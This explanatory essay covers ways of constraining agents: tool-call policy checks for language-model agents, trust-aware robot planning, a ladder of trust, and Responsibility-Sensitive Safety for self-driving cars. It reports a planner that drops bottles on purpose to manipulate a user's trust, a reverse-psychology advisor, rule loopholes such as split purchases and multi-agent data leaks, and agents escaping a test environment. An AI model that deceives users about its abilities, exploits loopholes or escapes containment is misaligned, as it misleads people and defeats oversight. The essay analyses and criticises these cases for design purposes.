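| Waive | It need not text her about changes of under 15 minutes | Sends nothing |

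The second rule would have blocked the package from the first section, which saved £60 by charging a client's account. A planner that has the rule drops the package and considers the direct flight instead, while one without it tries the package, fails and has to plan again. AtomicOrchid's reject button also removed options from a planner, but each tap covered one player and one task, whereas a policy applies to every plan until somebody changes it.

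Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Software can block a payment, but it cannot make an agent write a text. The software has to either do the job itself, as in the table, or hold something back until the agent complies. For example, it could hold the payment for a new flight until Ines has received a message about it.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out most of their actions by calling tools, which are functions such as "change a booking", so developers can check each call before it runs. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn sentences from a company's written policy into such checks. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call if its condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call unless its condition is true. For example, one rule for an airline's agent blocks calls to the tool that changes flights if the ticket is basic economy.

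Suppose Ines has a basic economy ticket and asks to fly a day later. The language model proposes the change, but the check finds the ticket's class in the airline's records and blocks the call. The agent gets an error message with the policy sentence behind the rule, so it can look for a permitted alternative, such as a new ticket. The check takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent cannot unlock a payment by stating that Ines agreed to it. Each confirmation also works only once, so the agent has to ask her again if a payment fails.

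*Agentao* (2026) describes software that can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. The software combines rules from several sources, including fixed safety checks, limits for the current job and the user's own settings, so that a broad permission cannot override a narrow restriction. *ActGov* (2026) gives the agent only the permissions its task needs. An agent booking a flight would have no permission to delete files, even if nobody had written a rule against it.

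These checks can make an agent more useful as well as safer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on a tool call's details and the state of a database could raise the share of tasks that an agent completed. If an agent wrongly cancels a booking, it may be unable to restore it, and the task then fails. Blocking the cancellation lets the agent try again. This improvement runs against the usual expectation that constraints reduce performance, though it should occur only when the blocked action would have spoiled the task.

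*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. If the firm caps each purchase at £300, the agent can still spend £400 on one trip by buying two £200 legs separately. An agent that can run its own code may also reach a forbidden result through a permitted tool.

Several agents working together create another loophole. One agent may have permission to read a client's file, and another to send emails. If the first passes a summary to the second, the second can email the client's details outside the firm although neither agent has broken its own rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this by tracking where information came from as it moves between agents, so that a rule about the file still applies to the email.

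Other rules are too vague for an exact check. Software can test whether a fare is refundable, but not whether an email might offend a client. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that some systems use another model to make such judgements, and its own method combines a model's verdict with exact checks. The result is then no longer guaranteed, because the model can make mistakes. *ActGov* uses a language model only to extract facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from a web page, and then applies fixed rules to make the decision. This is safer, but if the model gets the source wrong, a correct rule will still produce the wrong decision.

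### Trust as something the planner cannot see

A written policy applies equally to a nervous new user and to someone who has used the agent for years. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that accounts for the difference between such users. It controls a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

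The planner treats this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a Markov decision process, a planner chooses an action at each step, receives a reward, and moves to a new situation with probabilities that depend on the action. It aims to choose actions that maximize the expected total reward. In a partially observable process, the planner cannot observe part of the situation, so it assigns probabilities to what the hidden part might be and updates them as it gets new evidence.

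Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the evidence is whether they step in. To simplify, suppose trust is either low or high, and both are equally likely. People with low trust let the robot take the can 40 per cent of the time, and people with high trust 80 per cent. If the person lets the robot continue, the chance that their trust is high rises from 50 to 67 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.2). If they step in, the chance falls to 25 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.8).

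Trust also changes as people watch the robot. In the model it follows this rule:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

The values of α and β depend on what just happened, such as the robot moving a bottle successfully or dropping the glass. Suppose α is 0.9 and β is 0.7 after a success, and 0.7 and 0.6 after a failure. Trust of 4 then rises to 4.3 after a success or falls to 3.4 after a failure, while trust of 6 rises to 6.1 or falls to 4.8. These values of α and β are invented, but they match the pattern Chen and colleagues found in data from 222 people, where people with more trust gained less of it after a success and lost more after a failure.

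Two more formulas link trust to what the person does. In both, S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability:

- b = S(γ × trust + η), where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, and γ and η are numbers fitted to the data for each object.
- chance of letting the robot continue = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

The researchers set the rewards, including 0 for a person who steps in. The last two columns show the second formula's results if the person has the same belief about every object.

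| Object | Reward if the robot succeeds | Reward if it fails | Chance of letting it continue, b = 0.6 | Chance of letting it continue, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

Trust has little effect on whether people let the robot handle the bottles, because dropping one does no harm, but someone who doubts the robot will nearly always take over the glass. The robot should therefore start with the bottles, which people will probably let it handle, and leave the glass until they have seen it succeed.

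The formula makes choices more random when less is at stake. As an odd side effect, a confident person in the table intervenes more often for the bottle than for the glass. Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4, compared with −156.4 without it), and the version with trust has more adjustable parameters, which tends to improve the fit by itself.

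### Clearing the table

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. They tested both planners on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot, and the robot never dropped anything.

| Object | Fewer interventions with the trust-aware planner, online | Fewer interventions, real robot |
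|---|---|---|
| Fish can | 54% | 100% |
| Wine glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams with the trust-aware planner also earned significantly more reward in both experiments, but their average trust was not significantly higher. People who let the robot move the glass at the start trusted it much more after seeing it succeed, which offset the effect of those who had stepped in. The trust-aware planner did better because people's trust was higher by the time the robot reached for the glass.

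The experiments are good evidence that task order matters, but weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust. A designer could have got much the same result by programming the robot to start with the bottles every time, though the trials did not compare the planner with that fixed order. Estimating trust should help more when users differ a great deal and the best order varies between them. Because the robot never failed, every intervention was a mistake and more trust was always better.

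### Dropping bottles on purpose

The researchers then calculated what the planner would do if the robot dropped the glass nine times out of ten. Letting the robot try would now earn an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should step in. The planner therefore moved the glass to the start of the task, when trust is lowest and people are most likely to take over.

In another version, the robot could also fail deliberately, and successfully moving a bottle earned only 0.3. The planner had the robot start with the fish can to gauge how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, the robot went on normally. If they let it continue, the planner inferred that their trust was high and had the robot drop the bottles on purpose to lower it, so that they would be more likely to stop the robot when it reached for the glass.

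Dropping all three bottles loses the robot at most 0.9 in reward. If doing so makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass, the expected saving (0.12 × 7.8) exceeds this loss. At the original reward of 1 for each bottle, the increase would have to be 38 points. The robot's strange behaviour therefore depends partly on how low the reward for the bottles was set.

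Chen and colleagues also tried a planner that maximised trust. It reached for the glass first, because people would probably step in and never see it fail, and because an early failure would reduce trust less than a later one. It then tried to build trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs it scored an average of −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the planner that maximised performance. Trust helps the team only when it leads people to make the right choice about the glass, and a planner that maximises trust can score higher by hiding its failures from them. These results come from simulated people, and nobody has shown that a real person who watches a robot drop three bottles will take over the glass rather than switch the robot off.

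### Is this manipulation?

A robot that drops a bottle it could have carried gives its user false evidence about its abilities. The user may then judge the robot correctly on the glass but wrongly on bottles, and carry bottles by hand from then on. In Lee and See's terms, the robot improves calibration for one task by worsening it for another. The planner cannot account for this because it represents trust as a single number for the whole robot, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

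In the robot's defence, it had the same goal as its user, to keep the glass unbroken, and Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm could not speak. But a label reading "often drops glasses" would have worked without deceiving anyone. The planner also had no option to leave the glass for the person. It had to reach for every object on the table unless somebody stopped it, so it used deception partly because its designers had left out the honest option.

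Deception could also undermine the model. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Once a user finds out that the robot staged some of its failures, this assumption no longer holds, and a dropped bottle is no longer reliable evidence of the robot's ability.

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, found a similar problem in a simulated card game where players can lie about the cards they put down. A robot advised its human teammate on whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. When the researchers rewarded it only for the team's performance, it learned reverse psychology, giving a distrustful teammate the opposite of the right advice. They then added the teammate's trust to the robot's reward. Their formula applies this extra reward when trust is low, but their explanation of it describes the opposite.

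Rewarding trust discourages deception, but a planner will still deceive if the gain is large enough. The reward also brings back some of the problems of maximising trust. A rule that forbids the robot from giving advice it knows to be wrong would address the deception in the card game more directly, and software outside the planner could enforce it.

A planner can also treat trust as a requirement instead of a reward. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) planned routes for an automated car whose driver could take over at any time. The car had to visit three junctions in order. On the seven-point scale, the driver's trust had to stay at 2 or above on the way, with at least an even chance of being 6 or more on arrival. The planner looked for the route most likely to meet these conditions,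 and the researchers tested it with 21 people in a driving simulator.

This is close to treating trust as a design constraint. But a minimum only protects against too little trust, and a car could meet it by choosing roads where nothing difficult happens. Its driver would then trust it highly without knowing how it handles an oncoming truck. A designer could use the same method to set a maximum, such as requiring trust to be below 4 whenever the car approaches something it handles badly. The planner would then need an honest way to lower trust, such as a warning.

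### Moving tasks between teammates

Trust can also help decide who does a job. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose a "ladder of trust" for human-agent collectives, in which each member's trust in the others moves up and down as the work goes on. They divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity, which means keeping to the team's goals and to its legal and ethical limits. If the most capable member has lost its teammates' trust, the job can go to the next most suitable member, as long as that member is likely to stay within those limits.

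This was tested in a computer simulation of four agents finding their way out of a maze. Each agent gets a score for each job, from 3 if it can do the job without help down to 0 if it cannot do it at all. For helping trapped teammates, one agent scores 3, another scores 1 and the other two score 0. If the best helper loses the team's trust, the only substitute is the agent that scores 1. For collecting tokens, only one agent scores above 0, so no other agent can take over. Reallocating work by trust therefore requires a team with more than one agent able to do each job well, which costs money.

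If a team adds up the scores, an agent with 3 for capability, 3 for predictability and 0 for integrity gets the same total as one with 2 for each. It would be safer to require a minimum score for integrity and compare the agents that meet it on the other two.

Baber and colleagues suggest treating each allocation as a contract between the agent that does the task and everyone it affects. This could have helped the AtomicOrchid players whose orders changed because someone they couldn't see had refused a task. But the simulation had no human participants, so it does not show whether people's trust would change as it does in the ladder, or whether they would accept losing a task because of it.

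### A formula for keeping a safe distance

For self-driving cars, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned responsibility into a formula. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care and gives exact definitions for five rules:

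- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you cannot see well.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, a car has to keep far enough back to stop in the worst case that it could reasonably expect. The car in front brakes as hard as possible. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes only gently. The minimum gap is:

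d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration. The gentlest braking allowed for the rear car is b_min, and the hardest braking expected of the front car is b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², gentlest braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s².

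| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| Rear car braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² ÷ 8 | 57.8 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | 20² ÷ 16 | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | | 43.2 m |

That is 2.2 seconds of driving, close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep.

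If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has to make the "proper response". It can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² during the response time, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions takes each dangerous moment in turn. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, there is just enough room for the response to end, without a collision, in either a safe gap or a full stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the road with a computer-checked proof, and produced code that keeps the same guarantee.

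A planner can apply the rules to each nearby car separately and then follow the strictest limit. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up to escape one approaching from behind. If a rule did, the planner could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because test driving takes so long. They estimated that showing a car caused fewer than one death in a billion hours would take 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the software would restart the count. Waymo has since shown a lower injury rate with 271 million miles, so test driving can establish more than they suggested, but that distance is less than 1 per cent of the 30 billion miles they estimated.

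### Crashing without being at fault

A car that follows every rule can still crash. If it is surrounded by other cars on a motorway, it cannot escape when one of them swerves into it. It could rule out such crashes only by staying off the road. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that a car never causes a crash. If all road users followed the rules and the model's assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

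Fault depends on who failed to respond properly. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car is approaching on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while it still has room to stop, it has to brake, even though it has the right of way. If she steps out when it is too close to stop, the car is not at fault for hitting her. The degree of responsibility discussed earlier depends instead on whose choices could have changed the outcome, and a person or car can meet that test without being at fault.

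The rules apply to what the car has detected. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never recognised that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road, so the car would probably have applied even perfect rules to the wrong information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, for example by using independent systems to detect the same object.

The model also sometimes assigns responsibility in ways that are hard to accept. A modern car can brake at 10 m/s² on a dry road. Suppose the front car in the example does so to avoid a child. It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the car behind could hit it while obeying every rule. By the model's definitions, the front driver is responsible because she braked harder than the assumed limit of 8 m/s².

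### Who chooses the numbers?

Raising the limit to 10 would solve that problem, but it would increase the minimum gap from 43 to 48 metres. With no limit, a car would have to allow for the one in front stopping instantly, and the gap would be 68 metres. If cars are five metres long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,490 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps and about 980 with 68-metre gaps. Removing the limit would therefore reduce the road's capacity by a third, and human drivers would keep cutting into the gaps.

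Choosing the limit means deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for faster traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the numbers, with different values for robots and people, and for dry roads and ice. That seems right, because a carmaker that set its own numbers could make its cars faster and less often at fault by assuming other drivers brake gently. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. It restates RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, the same two kinds of rule Bradshaw and colleagues used.

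### Which of these suits a language-model agent?

| Approach | What it guarantees | What somebody has to measure | Use for language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules | No action that goes through the check breaks a written rule | The facts named in each rule | Already in use for tool calls |
| Trust-aware planning | Nothing, but better results on average if the model of people is right | Trust, inferred from what people do | Limited, because approvals reveal little |
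| Ladder of trust | Nothing | Each member's capability, predictability and integrity | Possible for teams of agents, but untested with people |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | The car does not cause a crash, as long as its sensors and assumptions are right | Distances, speeds and limits on what others do | Only where similar limits exist |

Enforced rules suit language-model agents best because nobody has to predict what the model will do. A developer only needs to control the tools through which it acts. This works only if the agent cannot bypass that control. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment although they had been told to stay inside.

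Estimating trust is harder for these agents than for a robot at a table. People approve nearly all of a coding agent's requests, so an approval is weak evidence of how much they trust it. Suppose people with high trust approve 98 per cent of requests and people with low trust approve 95 per cent. Starting from even odds, one approval raises the chance that trust is high to only 50.8 per cent. A refusal raises the chance that trust is low to 71 per cent, but refusals are rare. Failing on purpose is also much harder to justify for a language-model agent than for a robot arm, because the agent can tell the user in words what it does badly.

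If a developer does use trust estimates, those estimates should only be able to make an agent more cautious. An agent that estimates that its user trusts it too much could check with the user more often or show its evidence. It should not skip a required confirmation because it predicts that the user would have agreed.

RSS depends on physical limits, such as how quickly a car can stop, and nothing similar limits what the recipient of an email might do with it. But an agent could leave a delay before acting, much as a car keeps a safe distance. Ines's agent did this before it paid for the direct flight to Lisbon. Its delay assumes she reads her texts within two hours. If she misses the deadline because she was asleep, her firm would have to decide whether that assumption was reasonable, just as a regulator would have to judge an assumption about how hard a car brakes.
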